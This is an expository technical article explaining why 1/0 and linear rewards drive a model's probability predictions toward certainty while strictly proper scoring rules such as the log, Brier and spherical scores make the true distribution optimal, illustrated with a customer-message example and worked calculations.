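# Why some rewards push probability predictions to certainty and others do not

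## Probability predictions and training by reward

A model that answers questions with probabilities divides a total of 1 among the possible answers. Given a customer's message, it might put 0.6 on "wants a refund", 0.3 on "reports a fault" and 0.1 on "asks about an invoice". Developers often train such models by reward. The model responds, a program gives the response a numerical score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. The choice of reward influences which answer the model prefers and how much probability it puts on that answer once training has converged.

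Suppose two teams train copies of the same model on the same messages, and only the reward differs. Among messages that read exactly like the one above, 60% come from customers who want a refund, 30% from customers with a fault to report and 10% from customers with an invoice question. After training, one copy gives "refund" a probability of 100% and the other gives it 60%. Both copies pick "refund" as the most likely answer, so both are right on 60% of these messages.

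*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. The training set had 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of the necessary paragraphs removed so that many answers became uncertain. One run rewarded only correct answers. The other also scored a confidence figure that the model wrote beside its answer. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 63.0% and 62.1%, but the confidences stated by the model from the correctness-only run missed its actual success rate by 37 points on average, against 3 points for the other model. A model with 63% accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would also miss by 37 points. The comparison is imperfect because the model in the correctness-only run never practised stating a confidence and was asked for one only at test time.

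### The simplex, its corners and its interior

The prediction p is the distribution over options that the model outputs, and the target distribution q is the one that p should match. For the customer's message, q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The probability simplex is the set of all possible distributions over K options, where each distribution is a list of K nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. For three options, the simplex is a triangle.

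The corners, or vertices, of the triangle are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each gives all the probability to one option and is called a "one-hot" prediction. An interior point gives every option some probability, as q does. A point on an edge between two corners rules out one option and splits the probability between the other two, as (0.5, 0.5, 0) does.

Scardapane (2024) explains in *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* that picking the most probable option amounts to moving from p to the nearest vertex. The vertex nearest to q is (1, 0, 0), where the overconfident copy also ended up. Both copies therefore pick the same option and have the same accuracy.

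Targets can also be hard or soft. A hard target is one-hot, while a soft target spreads probability over several options. *GLiDE* (2026), which describes a decision model that learns from the probabilities of teacher models, gives (0.70, 0.05, 0.25, 0.00) as an example of a soft target. A hard target would indicate only that the first option is right, while this one also shows that the third is a plausible alternative and the fourth is not.

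### Logits and softmax

A neural network does not produce a point of the simplex directly. It computes one unrestricted number per option, the logit z(k), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ_j exp(z(j))

Softmax exponentiates the logits, which makes them all positive, and then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Logits of about 1.79, 1.10 and 0 have exponentials of 6, 3 and 1, and dividing these by 10 gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the logits.

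The probability of "refund" can't reach 1, because the other two exponentials would have to be zero, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. Widening the gaps between the logits only brings the probability closer to 1. Doubling the three logits raises it from 0.60 to 0.78, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.999. The increase also slows as the probability nears 1, because a small rise in one logit changes that option's probability in proportion to p(k)(1 − p(k)), which is 0.24 at the target of 0.60 and about 0.001 at 0.999.

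So in a run that "ends at 100%", the logits keep spreading and p moves toward a vertex without reaching it, even if the computer's rounding eventually prints 1.0. Finite logits can reach an interior end point, however, and training can settle there.

### Reward, policy gradient and advantage

Write r(a, y) for the reward when the model answers a and the true outcome is y. The expected reward averages over both:

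J(p) = Σ_a Σ_y p(a) q(y) r(a, y)

If the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a half-trained prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) gives J = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.41. J has a value at every point of the triangle, so it forms a surface above the triangle, and training that follows its slope climbs toward a peak. Some rewards also depend on the reported probabilities, in which case r takes p as an additional argument.

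Policy gradient methods, of which REINFORCE is the basic one, estimate the slope of J from sampled answers:

∇J(p) = E[ r ∇log p(a) ], with a drawn from p

The symbol ∇ means the slope with respect to the model's parameters, and E means the average over samples. The formula uses the identity ∇p(a) = p(a) ∇log p(a). Sampling produces the answer a with probability p(a), so the program can sample instead of summing over every option. As written, the formula holds for rewards that do not depend on p. If the reward depends on p, the usual update still treats the reward as a fixed number, so the update's direction can differ from the slope of J.

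The update raises the logit of the sampled answer in proportion to r(1 − p(a)) and lowers every other logit in proportion to r times that option's probability. For example, if the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), sampling "refund" and receiving a reward of 1 changes the three logits by amounts proportional to +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2.

Most implementations subtract a baseline b from the reward and use the difference, the advantage:

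A = r − b

The baseline is usually the mean reward of a group of answers to the same question. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026) samples 16 answers per question. With a 0/1 reward, 8 correct answers out of 16 would give a mean of 0.5, and so an advantage of +0.5 for each correct answer and −0.5 for each wrong one. A constant baseline makes the updates less noisy without changing their average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the average of ∇log p(a) is therefore zero. A group mean includes the sample's own reward, which shrinks the average update slightly but does not change its direction. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, also divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation.

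### What chance decides during training

The answer is one of the things that can be chosen at random. The model outputs p, the program draws an answer from p, and the reward depends on that answer alone. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), which concerns decisions about audio, treats training as a one-step bandit problem of this kind, in which the model takes one action and receives one reward. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, point out that this is sometimes the best feedback available. For example, an office that sends a court communication to one unit finds out whether that unit was right, but not which other unit would have been.

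The outcome is also random. Each customer wants one particular thing, so each training record has a one-hot label, even though q spreads probability over several things. The labels average out to q only over many records. If a program scores the whole of p against the recorded label, the model doesn't need to sample an answer, and the outcome is the only remaining source of randomness. A team that knows q can remove that too by averaging the score over q.

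The reported probability may itself be random. Antunes and colleagues describe Laya, an open decision model whose training adds random noise to the logits and rewards the resulting distribution. For example, noise of +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1 on the logits of q would raise the reported probability of "refund" from 0.60 to 0.72. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026), a comparison of training objectives for biomedical decision models, lowers the scale of such noise from 0.4 to 0.1 during training. A language model that writes "I am 80% sure" also gives a random report, because it samples the digits like any other text.

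These draws are easy to confuse because J(p) averages over all of them. But the reward applies to a different object in each case, and a formula that works for one can have a different peak when a program uses it for another.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies: of the answers it gives with probability 0.8, about 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the chosen answer, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

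ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model answers 100 messages with confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, then answers another 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, each with weight one half, so the ECE is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. Of the two copies trained on the ambiguous message, the one that reports 100% has an ECE of 0.40 and the one that reports 60% has an ECE of zero.

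A model can have a low ECE and still predict poorly. ECE uses only the top probability, so a prediction of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) scores as well as q itself. Scardapane also describes a model that reports 25% for each of four equally common classes, whatever the input. This model is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the classes apart.

High confidence is sometimes justified. If 99 of 100 customers who write "please return my money" want a refund, a prediction of 0.99 is appropriate. When the answer is fully certain, q is itself a vertex, and the model should approach it. For the ambiguous message, however, a prediction of 100% is overconfident even when the customer does want a refund. One can detect this overconfidence only by counting outcomes across many similar cases.

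*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on multiple-choice commonsense questions. The model's ECE was 29.9 points before training. Training that directly raised the log-probability of the correct option reduced it to 7.4. GRPO with a 0/1 reward reduced it only to 24.4, though with higher accuracy (73.7% against 68.6%), so the reward mostly left existing overconfidence in place. The reward may not explain the whole difference between the two methods, because only the reward-trained version wrote out its reasoning before answering.

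### Who relies on these numbers

Decision models, the clearest case, return a probability for each listed option instead of generated text, so that software can act on the numbers directly. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) describes Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe that classifies, scores, routes and verifies information. According to *Jev CEO* (AI Engineer, 2026), TypeSafe trains Jev so that answers given a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time, and developers can set thresholds below which a case goes to a person. One example in *Jev CEO* is a support system in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks eligibility.

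The other case is language models that output a confidence. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, the model reasons in text, gives an answer and then writes a number for how likely that answer is to be right. A program may use the number, or a doctor or lawyer may use it to decide whether to check further.

A decision threshold is reliable only if the probabilities it is applied to are accurate. Suppose a wrong automatic reply costs a firm $10 and a check by an employee costs $3. If the reply has a 60% chance of being right, sending it has an expected cost of $4, so the message should go to the employee. If the reported probability is 100% instead, the computed cost is zero and the reply goes out. Over many such messages, the firm loses an average of $4 each when it could have paid $3, and no employee sees the messages to notice the errors. Even calibrated probabilities do not settle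 every such decision. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) argues that the usual guarantees assume a decision-maker who knows nothing about the case beyond the prediction. An employee who remembers the customer may make a better decision than one based on the probability alone.

When training wrongly pushes a prediction to certainty, the reward is the most obvious cause, but sampling may also be responsible. Noh and colleagues trained models to give "A or B" the same probability as A and B together. On two model sizes, computing the objective exactly removed as much of the mismatch as estimating it from sampled answers. *StartLux-Decision* (2026), however, reports that in a model with 4 billion parameters, exact gradients cut calibration error from 5.1 to 3.9 points, while policy gradients on sampled answers brought no improvement. Together, these results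 don't settle whether the end point of training depends on the shape of J(p) or on how training draws its samples.

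## Why a reward for correct answers favours certainty

When a program can check answers, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the ambiguous message, predicting "refund" with 100% probability gets the highest average reward, even though the true probability is 60%.

### From sampled answers to a vertex

The derivation needs few premises. The model draws one answer a from p. The program scores that answer alone, and the score does not depend on p, so a sampled "refund" earns the same whether its probability was 0.60 or 0.99. Let r_a be the reward that answer a earns on average over the possible outcomes. The expected reward is then

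J(p) = Σ_a p_a r_a

Each p_a is multiplied by a constant, so J is linear in p and its graph over the triangle is a tilted plane. J(p) is an average of the rewards r_a, weighted by the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest reward. It reaches that maximum at the vertex where the prediction puts all its probability on the answer with the largest r_a.

With a 1/0 reward, the average reward r_a for answer a equals q_a, the share of cases where a is right. Predicting q gives J = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The more confident prediction (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) gives 0.564, and the vertex (1, 0, 0) gives 0.6. Each value is the accuracy of a model that samples its answers from that prediction. A model that samples from q answers "invoice" on 10% of the messages and is right on 10% of those. If it answered "refund" on them instead, it would be right on 60%.

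The target q in this example is soft, but the best prediction is still certain, because q affects J only through the average rewards. A team that knew q could give rewards of 0.6 for "refund", 0.3 for "fault" and 0.1 for "invoice" without looking at any labels, and J would be the same function. Making some correct answers worth more than others only changes which label gets 100% in the best prediction. If a correct "fault" were worth 3 instead of 1, the average rewards would be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, and the best prediction would be 100% "fault".

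This conclusion depends on the premise that the program scores one answer at a time. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an objective that draws several answers and counts only the best. With two draws, an option with probability p_k turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_k)², which is not linear in p_k. The paper proves that if m different answers are equally likely to be the right one, the only optimum gives each of them probability 1/m. For the customer's message, scoring two draws together moves the optimum from the vertex to (2/3, 1/3, 0), which is still not q.

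### The linear score

The problem remains even when no answer is sampled. Suppose the program reads the whole prediction and gives a reward equal to p_y, the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome y. This rule, called the linear score, gives a higher reward for putting more probability on what actually happened, but its average over outcomes is Σ_y q_y p_y, which is the same J as before. An honest report of q scores 0.46 on average, while claiming certainty in the most likely outcome scores 0.6. Mean absolute error has the same fault, because the absolute differences between p and a one-hot label add up to 2(1 − p_y).

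*SanSi* (2026), which describes another decision model, concludes that a 1/0 reward "trains the answer, not the probability". Antunes and colleagues also expect this kind of reward to make models overconfident, because it optimises accuracy rather than a proper scoring rule.

### Ties and convex rewards

When two options tie for the largest average reward, any prediction that divides all its probability between them is optimal. For q = (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), J equals 0.4 at the first two vertices and everywhere on the edge between them. If all three options tie, J is the same over the whole triangle. The true distribution q is optimal only when every option that can be right is equally likely. In this example, J is only 0.36 at q.

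A reward can also depend on p and still favour certainty. Suppose a right answer earns p_a instead of 1, as a bonus for confidence. The expected reward is then J(p) = Σ_a q_a p_a². This function is convex, so its value at any p is at most the average of its values at the vertices, weighted by p, and some vertex is again a maximum. In the example, reporting q earns 0.244 on average, while the best vertex earns 0.6.

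The convex reward is worse in one respect, because training that climbs the slope can stay at a wrong vertex permanently. At 100% "fault" the expected reward is 0.3, and moving one percentage point to "refund" lowers it to 0.294, so this wrong vertex is a local peak. Under the 1/0 reward the same move raises J from 0.300 to 0.303, and there is always some move from a wrong vertex that raises J.

### A scoring model's log-probability as the reward

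Open-ended writing has no answer key, so some developers use a language model's own confidence as the reward. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies this "endogenous" reward. The scorer is a language model that has already had supervised training on good writing. When the model being trained samples a token (a word or piece of a word), it earns the log-probability that the scorer gives that token.

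Their lemma uses the same linearity argument. For a fixed context, the expected reward is linear in the trained model's distribution over tokens, so always choosing the scorer's most probable token maximises it. According to the lemma, every optimum is deterministic, but under the accompanying proof an optimum can also spread probability over tied tokens. Noh and colleagues note the same kind of optimum for a reward of log q_a, which uses the target in place of the scorer.

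The lemma applies only if the scorer stays fixed, and Wang and colleagues froze it throughout reinforcement learning. If the model being trained were also the scorer, the reward would be log p_a, and J would be Σ_a p_a log p_a, the negative of the entropy. That function is convex and reaches its maximum of zero at every vertex, so certainty would still be optimal, but it could be certainty in any token.

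In their experiments, the entropy of the model's token choices fell during training, on both writing and mathematics. This agrees with the lemma but is not a clean test of it, because the reward averaged log-probabilities over a whole text, and choosing the most probable token at each step does not always give the best average. A small penalty for departing from a reference model also worked against complete certainty.

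### How training approaches a vertex

So far the argument has located the peak of J, and a training run need not get there. With softmax and exact slopes, each step changes the logit of option a by

η p_a (r_a − J)

where η is the learning rate. At p = q the three changes are proportional to +0.084, −0.048 and −0.036. A model that starts out perfectly calibrated therefore begins to drift towards "refund" at the first step.

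Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, prove that this update converges to the best vertex from any start, provided that each option has its own free logit. After t steps, the shortfall in expected reward has shrunk in proportion to 1/t. From equal probabilities over K options, with a learning rate of 0.4, it is at most 5K²/t, or 45/t for three options. They also prove that the update can't converge faster than 1/t, apart from constant factors. Halving the shortfall takes roughly twice as many steps in total, so a run that stops early may leave the model at 80% or 90% even though the reward has no optimum there.

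The path can be long because the step for each option is proportional to its probability. Mei and colleagues take rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and compare two nearby starting points. From (0.05, 0.01, 0.94), the model soon reaches the best answer. From (0.01, 0.05, 0.94), the logit of the second-best answer at first rises more than four times as fast as that of the best one, because it has five times the probability and nearly the same reward. The prediction moves towards the second vertex, where J is close to 0.9 and the best answer has very little probability and an advantage of only about 0.1. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) reports that escaping from this start takes more than 7,000 steps.

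Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (2020), call these regions "softmax gravity wells". They prove that, from some starting points, the time to leave a wrong vertex is at least inversely proportional to the initial probability of the best answer, so a tenfold smaller probability can mean a tenfold longer wait. They also ran the update 20 times with six options and random rewards. The runs with bad starts took many orders of magnitude longer to give the best answer 99% probability, so a model that is certain of the wrong answer may not have finished training.

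In practice, training estimates slopes from sampled answers instead of computing them exactly. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that the sampled update also converges to the best vertex with probability 1 when no two answers have equal average rewards. Their proof of the 1/t rate uses a very small learning rate, about 0.0002 for the customer's message. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves convergence for any constant learning rate. It also covers models whose logits are linear functions of shared features, under certain conditions on the features and rewards.

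Even when two answers tie for the highest reward, training tends to end in certainty about one of them. Mei and colleagues show that if one answer has slightly more probability, the expected update keeps increasing its lead until it has nearly all the probability. This happens even though every way of dividing the probability between the two answers earns the same expected reward.

Better optimisation doesn't remove the problem. Mei and Osband propose an update that gives less weight to samples with below-average rewards, especially when the sampled answer is rare. It leaves wrong vertices much faster and converges to the same best vertex, so the model becomes certain sooner. They also construct a case with parameters shared across inputs in which their update can stop at a suboptimal interior point. The convergence proofs therefore don't establish what a large network will do, but the reward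 alone still determines where the optimum is.

### When certainty is right, and when it costs nothing

Many questions, such as arithmetic problems, have one right answer. The expected 1/0 reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on that answer, as it should if the input determines the answer and the model can work it out.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a model solves 70% of a certain kind of problem and can't tell which ones it gets wrong. If it claims 100% confidence in every answer, its confidence is 30 points too high on average, even though each problem has a single correct answer. Similarly, a model might be justifiably certain what the customer wants if it could read the order history, but not if it sees only the customer's message.

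The other reply is that nobody looks at the probabilities. If a system uses only the most probable answer, the vertex costs no accuracy, and if it samples its answers, the vertex even gains some. The writing experiments of Wang and colleagues fit this reply: training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the scorer's log-probability lowered its entropy and still raised its results on eight of nine writing measures. (Other language models did the judging, and they scored quality, not variety.)

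Predictions pushed to certainty cause problems when software uses the probabilities. Antunes and colleagues route court communications down an organisation chart, one choice at a time, and stop when the top probability falls below a threshold. If every prediction gave one option 100%, this rule would never stop the routing. One way they score a whole route is to multiply the probabilities along it. If three choices each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another, the whole route has about a 22% chance of being right, but three predictions of 100% would give it a score of 100%.

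Probabilities are also useful when a firm changes its priorities. If it decides that catching a fault is worth three times as much as catching a refund request, it can use q to switch the answer to "fault". With a prediction of (1, 0, 0), the answer would stay "refund", and the firm would have to retrain the model.

### Whether rescaling repairs the harm

The standard fix is temperature scaling. Developers divide all logits by one number, the temperature, and choose the value that best fits labelled examples the model did not train on. Antunes and colleagues fit one temperature per type of question. They also bound each temperature, because if the model gets every example right, the best-fitting temperature falls towards zero and pushes the model's predictions towards certainty.

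Temperature scaling recovers q exactly if training has multiplied all of q's logits by the same factor. If that factor were ten, a temperature of ten would restore q. But training on a 1/0 reward does not multiply the logits by a single factor. Starting from equal probabilities and taking small exact steps, it brings the prediction for the customer's message to about (0.99, 0.0062, 0.0038). A temperature of about 4.8 then returns "refund" to 0.60, but the full prediction is (0.60, 0.21, 0.19) instead of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so "invoice" has nearly twice the probability it should.

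Noh and colleagues found a related limit of temperature scaling in a vision decision model they had not yet fine-tuned. Scaling reduced the mismatch between the model's probability for "A or B" and the sum of its probabilities for A and B only from 14.8 to 14.6 points.

Differences between questions are even harder to recover. Suppose half of the messages have a 60% chance of being a refund request and the other half have a 99% chance, but training has pushed both predictions to 0.999, with the remaining probability split evenly among the other answers. A single temperature can lower both predictions to 0.795, their average accuracy, which reduces the expected calibration error to zero. But the firm that pays $10 for a wrong reply and $3 for a check would answer the ambiguous messages automatically, because it would compute an expected cost of about $2 when the true figure is $4. No function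 of the final probabilities can separate the two kinds of message once those probabilities are identical.

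## Scoring rules whose best report is the true distribution

Rescaling can't restore what training has erased, so a team that needs usable probabilities should train on a reward whose optimum is q itself. For this, the program scores the whole report p instead of one answer drawn from it. If the outcome y comes from q and the reward is S(p, y), the expected reward is

J(p) = Σ_k q_k S(p, k)

The linear score also has this form, but the report that maximizes its expected value still puts all the probability on one outcome. The choice of S therefore matters as much as the decision to score the whole report.

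### Proper and strictly proper scores

The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score meant to give forecasters no reason to state anything other than what they believed. It takes the squared difference between each stated probability and what happened (1 for the category that occurred, 0 for the others), adds these up over the categories and averages over the forecasts. The score ranges from 0, for a forecaster who is always certain and right, to 2, for one who is always certain and wrong.

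In Brier's example it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would score 0.42 by stating a 30% chance of rain every time, and 0.44 by stating 20%. Declaring "no rain" with certainty every time would score 0.60, despite being right 7 times out of 10. Brier notes that the best constant forecast always matches the observed frequencies.

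Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general definition. A score is proper if, for every q, no report has a higher expected score than q:

Σ_k q_k S(q, k) ≥ Σ_k q_k S(p, k) for all p and q

A proper score is strictly proper if the two sides of the inequality are equal only when p = q. The inequality must hold for every q, because even the linear score has an optimum at q when all options are equally likely. Some authors treat scores as penalties and minimise them. Here a higher score is better, so Brier's score gets a minus sign.

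The difference between proper and strictly proper scoring rules is large in practice. Gneiting and Raftery's "zero-one score" is 1 if the option with the highest reported probability occurs and 0 otherwise. For the customer's message, reporting the true distribution q has an expected score of 0.6, but so does every other report that puts "refund" first, including (1, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.35, 0.25). Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes that accuracy is not a proper scoring rule. Under the definition above, it is proper but not strictly proper, and these ties make it useless for training probabilities. The 1/0 reward on a sampled answer is worse, because reporting q earns a lower expected reward than putting all the probability on "refund".

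### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, S(p, y) = log p_y. Its expected value splits into two parts:

J(p) = Σ_k q_k log p_k

= Σ_k q_k log q_k − Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

= −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the entropy of the target, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. It doesn't depend on the report, so training can raise J only by reducing the KL divergence.

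The divergence is never negative. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. Setting x = p_k / q_k gives

−KL(q‖p) = Σ_k q_k log(p_k / q_k) ≤ Σ_k (p_k − q_k) = 0

with equality only if p_k = q_k for every option. J is therefore highest at p = q and nowhere else. It is also strictly concave when every q_k is positive, because each log p_k is strictly concave, so there are no lower peaks where training could stop.

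For the customer's message, reporting q has an expected score of 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1, or about −0.898. The report (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) scores about −1.212 on average, and the gap of 0.314 is the KL divergence from q to that report. Compared with q, the overconfident report gains 0.41 when the customer wants a refund, but it loses 1.46 when there is a fault and 1.20 when the question is about an invoice, so it does worse on average even though the probability of a refund is 60%.

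With softmax, the slope of J with respect to the logit of option k is simply

q_k − p_k

When the predicted distribution p equals the true distribution q, all three slopes are zero, so training leaves a calibrated model unchanged. At p = (0.9, 0.07, 0.03), the slopes are −0.30, +0.23 and +0.07, so training lowers the probability of "refund". Under the 1/0 reward, the same training with exact slopes raises that probability from both starting points.

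Most supervised training already uses this score. Maximising it is the same as maximum likelihood, and its negative is the cross-entropy loss.

### The Brier and spherical scores

For several options, the Brier score as a reward is

S(p, y) = −Σ_j (p_j − 1[j = y])² = 2p_y − Σ_j p_j² − 1

where 1[j = y] is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 otherwise. The second form shows how it differs from the linear score. It is twice the linear score, minus a charge Σ_j p_j² that grows as the report becomes more concentrated (the final −1 has no effect on the optimum). Averaging over outcomes gives

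J(p) = −Σ_j (p_j − q_j)² − (1 − Σ_j q_j²)

The last bracket doesn't depend on p, and the squared distance is zero only at p = q.

The spherical score divides the linear score by the length of the report:

S(p, y) = p_y / √(Σ_j p_j²)

The expected spherical score is the length of the true distribution q times the cosine of the angle between q and the report p. It is highest when p and q point in the same direction, which two probability distributions do only if they are equal.

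These are the expected scores of four reports on the customer's message, with the linear score for comparison:

| Report | Log | Brier | Spherical | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | −0.898 | −0.540 | 0.678 | 0.460 |
| (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) | −1.212 | −0.688 | 0.624 | 0.564 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1.099 | −0.667 | 0.577 | 0.333 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −∞ | −0.800 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

All three strictly proper scores rank q first, but they don't all rank the other reports the same way. The log and Brier scores rank a report of complete ignorance above the overconfident one, while the spherical score does the reverse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that such differences persist even with unlimited data. They matter whenever a model can't represent q exactly, because the choice of score then determines which error the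 model ends up with.

### What makes a score proper

Gneiting and Raftery prove a general version of these results. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest report when the truth is q. For the log score G(q) is Σ q_k log q_k, for the Brier score it is Σ q_k² − 1, and for the spherical score it is the length of q. Now fix a report p and let the truth vary. The expected score Σ_k q_k S(p, k) is linear in q, so its graph is a flat sheet. If the score is proper, this sheet touches the surface G at q = p and never rises above it, which is possible for every p only if G is convex. If G is strictly convex, the sheet touches it at one point only and the score is strictly proper. The construction also works in reverse: any bounded, strictly convex G gives a strictly proper score. (This is convexity in the truth. The confidence bonus that led to a vertex was convex in the report.)

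Some scores for forecasts of continuous quantities depend only on the probability density reported at the actual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery cite a theorem by Bernardo that, under regularity conditions, every proper score of this kind is the log score times a nonnegative constant, plus a term that depends only on the outcome.

With three or more options, a smooth score f(p_y) that depends on p_y alone is proper only if f is logarithmic or constant. If the true distribution q is the best report, moving a little probability from one option to another can't raise the expected score, so q_k f′(q_k) has to be the same for every option. This must hold for every possible q, so x f′(x) has to be constant, which is true only of logarithmic and constant functions. The Brier and spherical scores avoid the restriction because they also depend on how the report divides the remaining probability.

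A strictly proper score stays strictly proper if one multiplies it by a positive constant, adds a term that depends only on the outcome, or adds another strictly proper score. Other changes move the best report away from the true distribution. If a team adds the linear score to the Brier score with equal weight, as a small bonus for putting probability on the right option, the best report for the customer's message moves from q to (0.725, 0.275, 0). "Invoice" gets probability zero, though one customer in ten has an invoice question. Gneiting and Raftery also warn that "skill scores", which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

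### When the optimum is an interior point

Under a strictly proper score, the optimal report is the true distribution q, so it lies in the interior of the probability simplex exactly when q has no zero entries.

If the target is one-hot, say (1, 0, 0), the expected log score is log p_1. It is highest at p_1 = 1, a vertex, as with the 1/0 reward. The log score's optimum is always the target distribution, so using it doesn't keep a model away from certainty when the target is one-hot.

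A soft target can also fail the condition. The example from *GLiDE*, (0.70, 0.05, 0.25, 0.00), has a zero in its fourth entry, so the optimum is on the boundary, and training would keep lowering the fourth logit while the other three probabilities settled.

### Soft targets and sampled labels

Few teams know q, so they usually score p against the hard label in each record. If the labels come from q, the average of log p_y over labels is Σ_k q_k log p_k, the same J that a soft target gives. For the Brier score, the average over labels differs from the squared distance to q by 0.54 for every p, so both have the same optimum.

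The labels must be drawn from q. In *Chinese Decision*, Yan and Guo (2026) train a family of Chinese-language decision models on soft targets where their data provide them, noting that this keeps information that would be lost if the most probable option replaced the distribution. If every copy of the customer's message were labeled with its most probable option, "refund", the best report would be 100% for "refund". Labels drawn at random keep the 60/30/10 split across many records, even though each label still names only one option.

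Sampled labels add variance to the slope. With the soft target, the slope on logit k is q_k − p_k. With a hard label, it is 1 − p_k if option k occurred and −p_k otherwise, which averages to q_k − p_k. At p = q, the soft target gives a slope of zero on every logit, but a hard label still gives slopes of (+0.4, −0.3, −0.1) when the customer wants a refund and (−0.6, +0.7, −0.1) when there is a fault. The variance of the hard-label slope on logit k is q_k(1 − q_k), or 0.24 for "refund".

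Averaging over n independent labels divides the variance by n. With 100 labels, the observed share of refunds typically differs from 0.60 by about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 labels by about half a point. The model's predictions have the same error, because maximising the total score is equivalent to fitting the observed frequencies, as *The geometry of proper scoring rules* notes. If 57 of 100 customers wanted a refund, 31 had a fault and 12 had an invoice question, the best fit is (0.57, 0.31, 0.12).

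All this assumes that the training data contain many labels for the same input, or that the model treats similar inputs alike. Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem about the average score over a whole population of input-outcome pairs, with one outcome per input. A strictly proper score has its best expected value only when the report equals the true conditional distribution for almost every input. Training still needs one of the two assumptions, because a training set is a finite sample. Exact wording rarely repeats, so most messages appear once, with one label. A vertex scores best on that record alone, and a network with enough capacity to memorise its labels could approach a vertex on every training message.

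Shared parameters prevent this. If a thousand differently worded messages get nearly the same prediction, their labels average as if they belonged to one input. Decision models often depend on this averaging. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions*, for example, uses one-hot targets for most items.

A model loses information when it gives the same prediction for inputs that have different probabilities. Suppose two kinds of message are equally common, with refund probabilities of 60% and 99%. A model that can't tell them apart does best by reporting 79.5% for both. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, the same as for a model that correctly reports 60% and 99%. But its expected log score for predicting refund or not is −0.507, while the model that tells them apart gets a better score of −0.365. The log score therefore rewards a model for learning to separate the two kinds, and ECE does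 not.

### Near the boundary

The log and Brier scores have the same optimum but penalize confident errors very differently. In Roitman's example, a model gives 99% to an event that then doesn't happen. The two-option Brier penalty, which counts only the event's own probability and so runs from 0 to 1, is 0.98, while the log penalty is 4.6. At 99.9999%, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, but the log penalty rises to 13.8. At 100% the log penalty is infinite, so a model scored this way should never give zero probability to something that can happen.

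This steepness helps correct a model that is confident and wrong. Suppose the model gives "fault" 0.999 and the other two options 0.0005 each. Under the log score, the slope on the "refund" logit is 0.60, close to the largest possible for this target. Under the Brier score, it is about 0.0013, more than 400 times smaller, because softmax multiplies the slope by the tiny probability of "refund" and the bounded penalty doesn't offset this. The Brier optimum is still q, but training may take a long time to leave a wrong vertex, much as with the 1/0 reward.

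A bounded score is easier to use as a reward than the log score, whose penalty has no limit. When training differentiates the log score directly, the gradient for each logit is never larger than 1 in size, however large the penalty. But a policy gradient multiplies its update by the reward, so one outcome that was given a probability near zero can dominate a whole batch. Damani and colleagues also need a bounded score when they add a score for stated confidence to a reward for correct answers.

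### What clipping does

A common compromise is to put a floor under the logarithm. In the reward that Yan and Guo use for most of their models, the log term for prediction p and target q is

Σ_k q_k max(log p_k, −9.21)

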